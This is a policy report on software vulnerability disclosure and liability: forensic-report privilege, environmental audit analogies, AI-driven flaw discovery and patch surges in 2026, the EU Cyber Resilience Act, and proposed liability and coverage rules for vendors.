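| Clark Hill, 2021 | Report on an attack on the law firm | No | The firm shared it with IT staff and the FBI, and it contained security advice |
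| Rutter's, 2021 | Report on a suspected breach at a retail chain | No | The contract was to find out whether a breach had happened |

The ruling on Premera, a health insurer, is the closest comparison to a vendor's AI scan. Scanning old code before any attack is also a normal business function, so putting a lawyer in charge would probably not keep the scan private. A lawyer's involvement can protect work with a narrower purpose. In a case about the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected work that a consultant did before a breach because the consultant's only role was to help a lawyer judge whether the company met a security standard.

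### How lawyers changed the written record

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). The interviewees included 23 lawyers, as well as forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, and the interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions, which makes that part of the study closer to a small survey.

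None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a forensic firm to write a final report, and about half told the firm not to write one as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. One lawyer had obtained written reports about three-quarters of the time before the Capital One ruling, but now went without one at least that often. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, because a client that followed three of nine suggestions might later have to explain in court why it had not followed the other six.

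Investigators described the practical damage when lawyers don't allow a written report. An engineer can't write down 7,000 internet addresses to block during a phone call, and an employee who heard the advice may leave before the company acts on it. IT managers lose a document they could have used to ask for a larger budget. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company's defences had been good, so the written record overstates how well companies protect themselves. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice or a lawyer's summary was enough.

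The effect was much weaker before an attack. Some lawyers softened the language of security assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a damning assessment as a draft. But most interviewees thought the benefit of finding weaknesses far outweighed the risk that a claimant would later use the findings. One lawyer considered it very unlikely that an assessment would identify the weakness that later caused an attack. A few worried that clients would test less.

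These findings complicate the knowledge rule in the economic example, under which a vendor saves money by not looking. The interviews suggest that legal risk distorts the record mostly after harm has occurred, when a lawsuit is likely and lawyers are in charge. But the study did not focus on software vendors. A vendor that scans its product mainly protects its customers, so it gains less from searching than a company that tests its own network, and the same legal risk could deter it more easily.

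The researchers could not establish how common each practice was, because they contacted prominent firms and then people whom interviewees recommended. They did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Several interviewees also had commercial interests, because breach lawyers sell confidentiality and forensic firms want room to do more work. The lawyers' admissions that they discouraged written reports are still persuasive, because they had little to gain by making them.

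Insurers, which pay for much of this work, still face this problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. That would give companies a financial reason to write down what happened, but claimants could still ask for the document.

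### What pollution audits suggest about self-inspection

Environmental regulators faced the same worry decades ago, that a factory inspecting itself might find violations and create the evidence for its own prosecution. Oregon responded in 1993 with a law that kept voluntary audit reports out of court, and more than 20 other states passed laws that protected the reports, reduced penalties for disclosed violations, or both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed keeping the reports secret but has offered penalty relief under its Audit Policy since the mid-1990s.

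Under the EPA's current policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, tells the agency within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

Keeping audits secret seems to have had little effect on its own. In a 1998 survey, the National Conference of State Legislatures found that state audit laws had no significant effect on whether factories audited themselves. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford later studied manufacturers in Michigan, which offered both secrecy and penalty relief. They found that factories with poor records were less likely to audit, and that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

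Penalty relief has worked better when regulators also inspect. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In a 2011 paper, they found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Their 2010 study of factories under the Clean Air Act found that companies were more likely to keep such commitments under heavy surveillance, and less likely to if they had a history of violations.

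Companies may also use disclosure strategically. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy with those that EPA inspectors found, and the self-reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork. Stafford (2007) found that facilities that reported themselves faced fewer inspections afterwards, so a company might report a minor violation to keep inspectors away. Short and Toffel also found that regulators shifted their attention away from such companies, but considered this justified because the companies improved. The studies examined different violations and outcomes, and both accounts could be true of different companies.

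Pollution audits and software scans create similar incentives. In both, the company can inspect more cheaply than the regulator, the inspection produces a dated record of the problem, and outsiders bear much of the harm if nobody looks. The vendor's temptation to disclose 300 trivial flaws and keep quiet about a fundamental design error resembles what Pfaff and Sanchirico found.

A factory that discharges too much waste is already breaking the law, so the regulator can offer to reduce the penalty. But a vendor with an unrepaired flaw in old business software usually breaks no US law. Its main fear is a customer's lawsuit, which a regulator's promise of leniency would not prevent. The comparison fits the EU better, because from December 2027 vendors there will face fines for failing to test or repair products covered by the full regime.

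Reporting an unrepaired software flaw to a regulator carries a risk that reporting a leaking pipe does not, because an attacker who steals the report could use it. The EPA's 60-day correction period also works only if a company finds few enough violations to fix in time. A vendor that has 80 confirmed flaws and can repair 30 a year could not meet it.

Software may now be easier to inspect than factories. EPA inspectors had to visit a site, but outside researchers with AI tools can examine a widely used product without the vendor's consent. If Short and Toffel's result carries over to software, these researchers' searches should make vendors more willing to report their own flaws. Vendors would not face this pressure over old software that outsiders can't obtain.

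### Surveys of researchers and maintainers

Outside researchers can pressure vendors only if they are willing to report flaws. A 2016 survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found that 92 per cent of researchers generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. But 60 per cent said the threat of legal action might stop them working with a vendor. This supports Park and Park's assumption that a vendor can drive well-meaning researchers away by threatening them. The researchers volunteered for the survey, so it probably overrepresented those who already favoured coordination.

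*Unaware and Uncertain*, a 2025 Linux Foundation survey of people who work with open-source software, found that 62 per cent knew little or nothing about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Only 28 per cent correctly named 2027 as the year it would apply in full. Among manufacturers, 46 per cent relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. The survey predates the EU's reporting duty by more than a year, and awareness has probably risen since. Even so, the Act can't have changed the behaviour of companies that had not heard of it, so a study comparing vendors before and after its adoption in 2024 would probably find little difference.

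### Applying older results to AI discovery

The studies agree that outsiders influence companies when they can reveal what a company would prefer to hide. Vendors patched faster after a flaw was published, and factories reported more violations after enforcement. The studies conflict on whether telling the general public helps. Publication had a larger measured effect on patches than breach notices had on identity theft, possibly because publishing a flaw gives one vendor a specific task, while a breach notice leaves thousands of customers to each work out what to do.

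Most of the data come from before 2023, when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. The lawyer who thought a security assessment would rarely identify the weakness behind a later attack was probably right about human testing. If a program has 100 flaws and attackers use one at random, a traditional test that lists five of them has a 5 per cent chance of including that one, while an AI scan that lists 80 has an 80 per cent chance. Keeping the findings is therefore much riskier legally than it was for the companies in the interviews, unless the vendor repairs what it finds.

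Publication may also be less effective now, because a vendor with hundreds of confirmed flaws can often speed up one repair only by postponing another. Arora's estimates and Project Zero's averages don't include the repairs that vendors postponed, so a deadline could shorten the repair times in such a study without making customers safer.

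## What vendors did in 2026

Project Zero's data came from about ten reports a month, but in 2026 individual companies dealt with hundreds of flaws at a time. Disclosure ledgers, monthly updates and public advisories record part of what they did. Every large vendor faced the same AI tools, similar publicity and overlapping laws within a few months, so there is no control group to show how they would have behaved under other rules. The dates provide limited evidence about the effects of those rules, because a duty that began in September can't explain a surge in July unless vendors were already preparing for it.

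### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of the affected projects and knew of 629 patches.

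Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had passed through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and these may include false alarms. The reports are therefore not simply a subset of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, more than 4,000 of which had not gone to maintainers through the firms. Some of those are duplicates of known bugs, or bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, which the firms still count as real. Others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them, so Anthropic holds its own list of known unfixed flaws in other people's software.

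*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), by an Oracle engineer, reproduces the totals from when the count first appeared in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, gives the May figures for candidates and unreviewed reports.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
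| Of those, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received six or seven new reports for every patch they released. The number of reported but unpatched findings rose from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

The November share is low partly because many of the reports were recent. The May reports are a fairer test, since maintainers had held them for more than five months, well past the 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of that group. Vendors fixed 93 per cent of the flaws Project Zero reported to them. The comparison is rough because most of the May reports had gone out unreviewed. Anthropic also later struck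 out many reports as duplicates, which would shrink the May group.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90-day period. Some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself. There were also too few people to do the work, and several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. By November the 90-day period was a weaker explanation, at least for the earlier reports, but the shortage of people remained. Maintainers had responded in some way to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

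Anthropic also put the average repair time for a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. That average can cover only flaws already repaired, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these businesses fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. Neither group had a legal duty that depended on how many flaws it knew about.

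### VulnCheck's criticism of the figures

Almost five months after the programme's April launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's headline totals with its ledger. The ledger has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The headline total was 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed, across 113 projects. The totals for public identifiers did not match either. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, so its dates did not show when each finding became public.

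The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed, which led Garrity to doubt the 91.4 per cent accuracy rate that Anthropic was then reporting. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry also counts as withdrawn when someone edits its details and it receives a new number. But the wider suspicion that the totals were too high proved correct in November, when Anthropic lowered three of them, including the number of findings reported, after discovering that many findings duplicated its own earlier ones. Garrity's count of the ledger had found only two entries marked as duplicates.

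Garrity's most useful criticism for judging vendors concerns the severity ratings. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. In Anthropic's own data from May, outside firms likewise confirmed only 62.4 per cent of the findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own projects, which the outside firms lack.

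These ratings affect how a vendor's record looks. If half the flaws rated serious are minor, a maintainer who postpones them may be prioritizing sensibly. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that findings become outdated while they wait for review. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when customers distrust free sources, but anyone can check its comparison against the public ledger.

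### The record releases of the large vendors

Several large companies fixed and published record numbers of flaws. The table below shows the July figures for Google, Oracle and Microsoft, from a Bloomberg report carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, July | 433 | 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier |
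| Oracle, July | 1,449 | 309 in July 2025 |
| Microsoft, July | 642 | Nearly five times the July 2025 figure |
| Microsoft, October | 1,413 | 1,261 in the whole of 2020, previously its record year |
| Microsoft, November | 1,094 | Nearly 1,000 in September 2026, a record at the time |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 found while testing Mythos | More than ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model |

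Microsoft ships most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and outside analysts' independent counts differ mainly because they cover different products. For October, Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again*, counts 1,102 flaws in Windows alone, while Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, counts 1,413 across all products. For July, accounts limited to Windows report 570 flaws, while Bloomberg reports 642.

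Full counts also differ, though by less. gHale's *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists two more flaws for October than Kovacs did. Such gaps usually arise because analysts disagree about whether to include reissued older records, component flaws numbered by another organisation, and cloud service faults that Microsoft had already fixed. For November, Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports 1,094 formally listed records, including 726 for Windows and 174 for Office. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counted about 1,090 new records, called the total "a bit confusing" and wondered whether the exact number still mattered. The exact number would matter to a regulator that wanted to rank vendors by how many flaws they fix.

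The share of flaws that vendors found themselves is a better measure of their willingness to look. Google's own staff and tools reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws, and Mozilla's own testing found the 271 in Firefox. Both companies did this work more than a year before the CRA's testing duty was due to apply.

Microsoft's account of its flaw counts changed over the year. In April it said that a large release did not reflect a significant rise in AI-driven discoveries, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. It credited one flaw that month to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. In May it disclosed its own AI system, codenamed MDASH, which had found 16 of that month's flaws. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) counted more than 137 in total. Microsoft wrote in *A note on this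 month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that it expected releases to keep growing "for some time".

By July the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, was explaining that AI helped engineers find flaws that had been in the code for years. TechSpective's *Microsoft's Patch Surge Is Sign to Rethink the Process* (2026) reports that he presented the higher volume as evidence that defenders were improving. Microsoft also uses automation to process more suspected flaws and review new ones sooner, whereas a vendor that wanted to delay learning of its flaws would slow that review down.

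Adobe moved to two patch releases a month, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), and fixed 110 flaws in its first November release. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times its usual number of patches in one spring release.

### Silent fixes and other signs of silence

Vendors could publish large numbers of flaws and still fix many others without disclosing them. Four practices would suggest that they were hiding flaws or avoiding learning about them: fixing flaws without notice, putting several flaws under one record, ending support early, and closing the programmes that pay outsiders for reports.

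There is firm evidence of silent fixes in open-source software. Of the 97 findings that maintainers had patched by May, nine had neither a CVE record nor an identifier from GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code and publish security notices. Of the 75 serious ones, ten had no public advisory. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory and says that some shipped fixes without one. The November count of 733 identifiers can't be used to update the proportion, because it includes findings with both kinds of identifier and flaws that nobody has patched. Anyone can read the changed code, so an attacker who watches a project will see a silent fix even if the project's users don't.

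Silent fixing in closed commercial products is mostly suspected rather than documented. By May, the roughly 50 companies in Anthropic's programme had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and no public list matches those flaws to advisories. For some of the flaws, a notice would have been useless. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious, but it runs much of that software on its own machines, so customers have nothing to install. But if a supplier fixed a remotely exploitable flaw in a program on its customers' servers and called the update routine, customers who put off installing it would remain exposed. Outsiders could detect this by comparing the old and new versions of the program, which AI tools make easier, but no published study appears to have done so across many vendors.

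Published advisories can also contain very little information. In the November release, Microsoft marked one flaw in its Azure OpenAI service as requiring customer action, but Childs found that the advisory did not tell customers what to do. Childs also warned that sparse wording in several other advisories made it hard to judge which flaws could spread between machines without user action. Such an advisory would fully comply with a rule that counts advisories.

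Vendors are known to group several flaws under one CVE record, but they do it openly. Mozilla has for years put many of the memory errors that its own developers find in a Firefox release under a single record, so the number of records is a poor guide to the number of repairs. Anthropic's public list of CVE records also includes several single findings that have two records each, in FreeBSD, FreeRDP, wolfSSL and other projects. There is no good evidence that vendors grouped flaws in 2026 to make their totals look smaller. The largest companies may even have had an incentive to report higher totals, since Microsoft presented a high count as a success.

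Vendors could also shorten support periods, because every old version they maintain needs its own tested patches. The most prominent change of the year, however, was an extension. Microsoft had planned to end free updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, extended them for a year after complaints, and then quietly added another year, to October 2027, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft has hundreds of millions of users, so its decision does not show what suppliers of hospital or factory software will do, since they can end support with far less publicity.

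The curl project stopped paying bounties for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 because poor submissions, many of them written with AI, were taking up its few maintainers' time. It still accepted unpaid reports. Some commercial vendors may close their bounty programmes to learn of fewer flaws, but evidence of that motive would be in internal documents, which seldom become public without a lawsuit.

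### Whether customers installed the fixes

Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Customers had more reason to fix these flaws quickly than most others, because the US government had publicly warned that attackers were using them.

By this strict measure, an organisation that patched 495 of 500 affected machines has not fully fixed the flaw, though it has removed most of the danger. The study draws mainly on data from before 2026, so the record releases can't have caused the fall. It shows that customers were already behind when those releases arrived.

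Administrators' work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws. Windows updates are cumulative, so a computer receives hundreds of repairs in one installation, and most of the effort goes into checking that the update breaks nothing. Choosing what to install first is harder. Childs judged that 30 of the November flaws could spread unaided, down from 59 in October, and an administrator who relied on that list could start with about 3 per cent of the release. iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size* reports that Microsoft has proposed sorting flaws into such cohorts.

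Delay has also become more dangerous. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted in Carrier Management, puts the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 the year before. Childs thinks AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding new bugs in closed-source software, which would explain why each of Microsoft's last two releases contained only one flaw that attackers were already using. On that view, a vendor that publishes a thousand fixes protects the customers who update within a day or so and gives attackers a thousand leads for attacking the rest. Rescorla raised this objection in 2004, and the Verizon figures suggest that many customers don't update that quickly.

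The low rate of installation also weakens the case for making vendors pay for every loss. In the 100-flaw example, a repair paid off only if installations prevented at least 40 per cent of the harm. Verizon's 26 per cent is not directly comparable because it measures complete repairs rather than harm avoided, but it is low enough to suggest that repairs may fall short of that threshold in practice.

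### The first weeks of EU reporting

The CRA's duty to report exploited flaws had been in force for less than three months by early December, and neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published the number of reports. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November but does not include the number of reports.

Google's analysts counted 141 newly disclosed and exploited flaws worldwide in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month. ENISA therefore probably receives tens of reports about exploited flaws each month, plus some for severe incidents and for older flaws that attackers start exploiting after a patch. Microsoft's October and November releases together fixed about 2,500 flaws, two of which attackers were known to be using. If Microsoft learned of those attacks after 11 September, the CRA required it to report both. It did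 not have to report the others unless attackers later used them.

Companies do not seem to have been well prepared. The day before the duty to report flaws within 24 hours began, the German digital industry association Bitkom said that only three in ten companies were ready. In an interview in *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (Zorz, 2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance firm Copla, said boards were still concentrating on the CE mark that products will need from December 2027. He thought the mark attracted attention because it looks like a project with an end date, whereas the reporting duty is permanent and applies every day of the year.

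Old products are the harder problem. Bakas advises vendors to keep a register of every version still in use, because companies can usually list what they sell now but not the firmware that a customer installed in 2021 and never updated. Without a register, a vendor can't warn users of an old version that attackers are exploiting it. Bakas suggests that vendors pick a product they stopped selling in 2020 and ask whether they or the customer would hear of an attack first.

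Bakas also believes that a company knows of an attack once a customer has told an account manager, even if the security team has not heard about it. The Commission's guidance is more lenient, since it allows time for an initial assessment. If vendors adopt the stricter reading, they will route complaints from sales and support staff to one place and report sooner. Copla sells compliance services, so its chief executive benefits from strict readings. One interview also does not show how many vendors have taken the advice.

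For now, low filing numbers could mean that attackers exploited few products, that vendors were slow to reach a reasonable degree of certainty, or that companies did not know they had to report. ENISA had promised to accept voluntary reports soon after the launch but now gives no date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so nobody can yet observe whether vendors would voluntarily report flaws that attackers have not used.

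### Causes other than the law

The timing suggests that law was not the main cause of the year's surge. Chrome went from 11 fixes to 433 in a year when no new legal duty to find or repair flaws took effect for it. Oracle and Microsoft set their records in July, before the CRA's reporting duty began, and that duty covers attacks rather than discoveries. The EU's new compensation rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the United States, the budget office withdrew the compulsory attestation forms in January, which gave government suppliers less legal reason to search for flaws.

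Better search tools account for the fortyfold jump in one browser within twelve months, and the change in Microsoft's own explanation between April and July, more easily than preparation for the CRA does. Chrome's director of engineering, Doug Turner, credited advances in AI models and the investment that went with them. Vendors may also have acted in anticipation of the CRA, which has been law since 2024, because a company that expects to sell new versions after December 2027 has a reason to remove flaws from the code it will reuse. But that preparation would probably build up over several years and would not produce such sudden changes.

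These explanations come from interested parties. Google and Microsoft sell AI, and Microsoft released another AI security tool in late July, so both gain when customers credit AI with the results. Legal advice about future liability would be confidential, and an executive who ordered a search for flaws partly on a lawyer's recommendation would have no reason to say so.

Publicity probably encouraged vendors to publish the flaws they found. Anthropic's announcement in April named prominent companies as partners, and customers then expected results from them. A high flaw count looked like diligence, and it carried little stigma because every competitor was publishing one too. The nonbinding CISA pledge, which Microsoft and Google both signed, may have helped make it standard to issue a record for every serious flaw.

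Deadlines set by finders explain less about how vendors behaved in 2026 than they did in Project Zero's data. They could not apply to the 401 Chrome flaws that Google found itself, and most open-source maintainers who were given deadlines missed them. A threat to publish works on a vendor that can reassign engineers, but many of Anthropic's reports went to volunteers who have no engineers to reassign. The prospect of outside discovery may still have influenced even the companies that received few reports. Google and Microsoft knew that other people with similar models would soon examine the same products.

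That pressure hardly affects the maker of a billing system used by 40 hospitals. Such a supplier has no public record of its fixes and no analysts counting them each month, and it may never have issued a CVE record. If it published no flaws in 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had searched its code and quietly repaired everything, found flaws and left them, or never looked.

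## Proposed rules and how they fit the evidence

Lawyers and security specialists have proposed several ways to make vendors look for flaws and fix them, many before AI made the search easier. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* covers 123 works on software liability published between 1967 and 2023. Of these, 34 favoured writing secure-development standards into law, but only one discussed requiring vendors to audit their code or test it with simulated attacks.

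The evidence so far suggests four tests for any proposed rule. It should leave vendors better off for having looked for flaws, make sense for vendors that can't repair everything at once, cover products already in use, and let someone outside the company check compliance.

### Liability for basic defects, with a safe harbour

Jim Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), proposes a law under which a regulator would list basic defects that no product should contain. A vendor whose product had one would be liable without proof of carelessness. Vendors that followed sound development practices would have a safe harbour against claims over flaws that are hard to detect. Courts would decide the cases in between by asking whether the design was defective, as they do for cars. Liability would arise only if an attacker used the flaw and caused damage. Dempsey would also set aside the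 economic loss rule, so the accounting firm robbed through the file-sharing program could sue for its $3 million.

According to *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards* (Livesay, 2024), the regulator would base its list on common flaws that attackers routinely exploit. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky, who made a similar proposal in Lawfare, give the example of an administrator account with a built-in password that nobody can change. They see little risk of deterring useful work, because no vendor has a good reason to build a product that way.

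Critics doubt that a list can be clear-cut. Steven Lipner, whom Musser cites, sees limited value in lists of flaws that vendors must always fix, since even a bad practice may be reasonable where an attack is unlikely. The requirement of actual damage largely answers this objection, because a vendor would not be liable for a harmless instance. Schneier welcomed Dempsey's scheme in *On Software Liabilities*, but a reader, Robert Thau, objected that a vendor can understand a type of defect and still be unable to find every instance of it. AI scanning weakens that objection, though it will still miss some instances.

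Because the vendor is liable for listed defects whether or not it knew of them, not knowing about them no longer saves it money, though not knowing about other flaws still may. If 20 flaws in the 100-flaw example were of listed types and the knowledge rule covered the others, the vendor's cheapest option would be to search for only those 20. That would cost it $850,000, compared with $1.4 million for no scan and $1.75 million for a full one.

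The safe harbour has a different weakness, because its conditions can become outdated as tools improve. A flaw that was hard to detect in 2024 may take an AI tool an hour to find now, so a safe harbour based on older practices could protect a vendor that never ran a modern scanner. Someone would have to update the conditions, and participants in the debate have suggested several federal agencies for the job. Another proposal would protect vendors that check before release for flaws already listed in the National Vulnerability Database. Because the database is public, a vendor could not meet that condition by avoiding knowledge of flaws, but the condition would not cover flaws that only the vendor had found.

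R Street's *Software liability* reports that Utah, Connecticut and Ohio have passed safe harbour laws for companies that suffer data breaches. It adds that Pugh, who helped draft a similar bill in New Jersey, considers these laws a possible national model. They protect companies that hold data, so they offer no direct evidence of how software vendors would respond.

### Limiting who may sue

Musser thinks most proposals are wrong to limit liability to security flaws and leave out other errors. In 2017 a state-backed group hid the destructive program NotPetya in a Ukrainian company's accounting software. By Musser's account, it caused about $10 billion in damage, similar to CrowdStrike's faulty update. Most proposals could make the Ukrainian company liable, because an attacker was involved, but not CrowdStrike. Yet commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners and that the Ukrainian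 company could have done almost nothing to stop the attack.

Musser would instead allow lawsuits over careless errors of any kind, but only by people who have a contract with the developer or stand in nearly the same position. The second group would be small, and might include law graduates who rely on custom software that a state agency has bought to report their exam results.

One proposal would model software liability on professional malpractice. Clients can seldom judge an accountant's work, so American law lets them sue for careless work that costs them money, and courts are wary of contract terms that exclude this liability. Software buyers have the same difficulty because they rarely see the source code. A court would ask whether the developer had used the skill and care normal in the profession, usually with the help of expert witnesses. In exceptional cases, a jury could decide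 that normal practice was itself too lax.

This would leave many victims without a claim, including the patients whose data leaked through MOVEit, because they had no contract with its maker, Progress Software. Musser replies that the business that bought the software usually loses far more than any one individual, so its claim alone would keep most of the deterrent effect. A company such as Nuance, which settled with its patients, could try to recover the money from Progress if it had bought the program from them. This argument is weaker for a dental practice that can't afford a lawsuit.

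*The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) examines what happens after a court finds a vendor liable, which most proposals neglect. One flaw can harm every customer at once, which makes the risk hard to insure. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's draft law would cap damages at 15 per cent of a vendor's annual revenue, but the cap appears to apply to each suit separately. SolarWinds had 425 of the 500 largest American companies as customers. If each had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed more than 63 years' revenue. Even Musser's own rule could bankrupt a vendor with millions of direct customers, and Musser concedes that it might need other limits.

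A malpractice standard suits a vendor that can repair only 30 flaws a year, because an expert can testify that it chose the right 30. It also removes the advantage of not looking for flaws, but only once competent developers routinely scan their code. Browser makers have probably reached that point, but makers of old billing systems may not have. Neither Musser's rule nor Dempsey's would cover legacy products unless Congress applied it to software already sold. Under Musser's rule, a hospital might also have to show that its contract with the supplier was still in force.

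### The share of known flaws that a vendor fixes

Sistany proposes a measure that does not depend on lawsuits, in which a vendor would calculate its coverage, the share of identified flaws it had fixed, before each release. A flaw would count as fixed only if it were gone from the product. If the vendor only blocked the attack, for example by switching off a function, the flaw would count as identified but not fixed, and the vendor would report it separately.

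Suppose a vendor has confirmed 200 flaws in a new version. It fixes 150, blocks attacks on 20 and leaves the other 30 alone. Its coverage is 75 per cent, and it is about to ship 50 known unfixed flaws. Sistany would either set a minimum coverage below which the release could not go ahead unchanged, or require a named person to accept the 50 flaws in writing, with a date for reviewing them.

More familiar measures, such as average repair time, can hide such a backlog because they cover only repaired flaws. Qualys, a security company that worked on Verizon's 2026 breach study, found that organisations still took a median of nine days to close a flaw after detecting it, although their workload of exploited flaws had grown by 78 per cent. The share of such flaws that they left untouched rose from 12 to 16 per cent. These figures cover customers installing patches. Sistany knows of no equivalent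 for vendors, so nobody can yet say what a normal coverage figure would be.

The most obvious way to inflate the figure is to search less. If the vendor stops scanning its old login module, it might identify only 120 flaws in the next version, fix 108 and report 90 per cent. Sistany would therefore make vendors publish the scope and settings of their scans alongside the figure, so a buyer could see that the login module was no longer scanned. The vendor could also keep awkward findings out of the calculation by leaving them unconfirmed. Publishing the number and age of unreviewed findings would expose that.

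All this still depends on the vendor's honesty. Sistany proposes a record that reaches a third party "without passing through the vendor's editorial control". A scanner might send the date, scope and number of findings from every run straight to an auditor. No authority gets automatic reports from vendors like those CISA gets from agencies under Directive 26-04. Even with automatic reports, a vendor could run a second, private scan and send the auditor only the weaker scan's results. An auditor would need access to the engineers' own records to catch this.

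Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, might hold such a record. It collects findings about flaws from government and industry, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate repairs without ordering companies to make them. When the programme launched, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

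Vendors will want legal protection before they hand over such information. A 2015 American law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats, but it was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. In an interview with Tews (2026) for *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, the policy analyst Evan Swarztrauber gave the sceptic's view: "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning." A narrower rule could protect reporting, as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does, while leaving the vendor liable for failing to repair the flaw. In the pollution studies, leniency worked better alongside inspections, which supports giving the auditor access as well.

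### Figures in purchasing contracts

A large buyer could demand coverage figures now, without a new law. Sistany considers this the fastest route, since Directive 26-04 already requires agencies to review their contracts. A contract could require the vendor to report the coverage figure and the scope of the scan with each release, and let an auditor check both. The vendor should report totals and keep the details of individual flaws, because every copy of those details gives attackers another place to steal them.

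Small buyers have little power to make suppliers disclose these figures. A hospital that has used the same billing system since 2009 may have no affordable alternative, and its supplier knows that. Hospitals could negotiate together, and a supplier that has calculated the figure for one large customer can give it to the others with little extra work. Buyers would also need to interpret the figures carefully, because choosing the vendor with the highest one would reward whichever had the weakest scanner.

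The Illumina settlement suggests that such terms can have legal force in federal contracts, where an insider can report a false figure even if there has been no attack. But the White House made supplier attestations optional in January 2026, so federal buyers now ask for less. For legacy products, buyers have the best opportunity to ask for such terms when a support contract is up for renewal. Since an old product may have no new release, the buyer would have to ask about known flaws in the version it is running.

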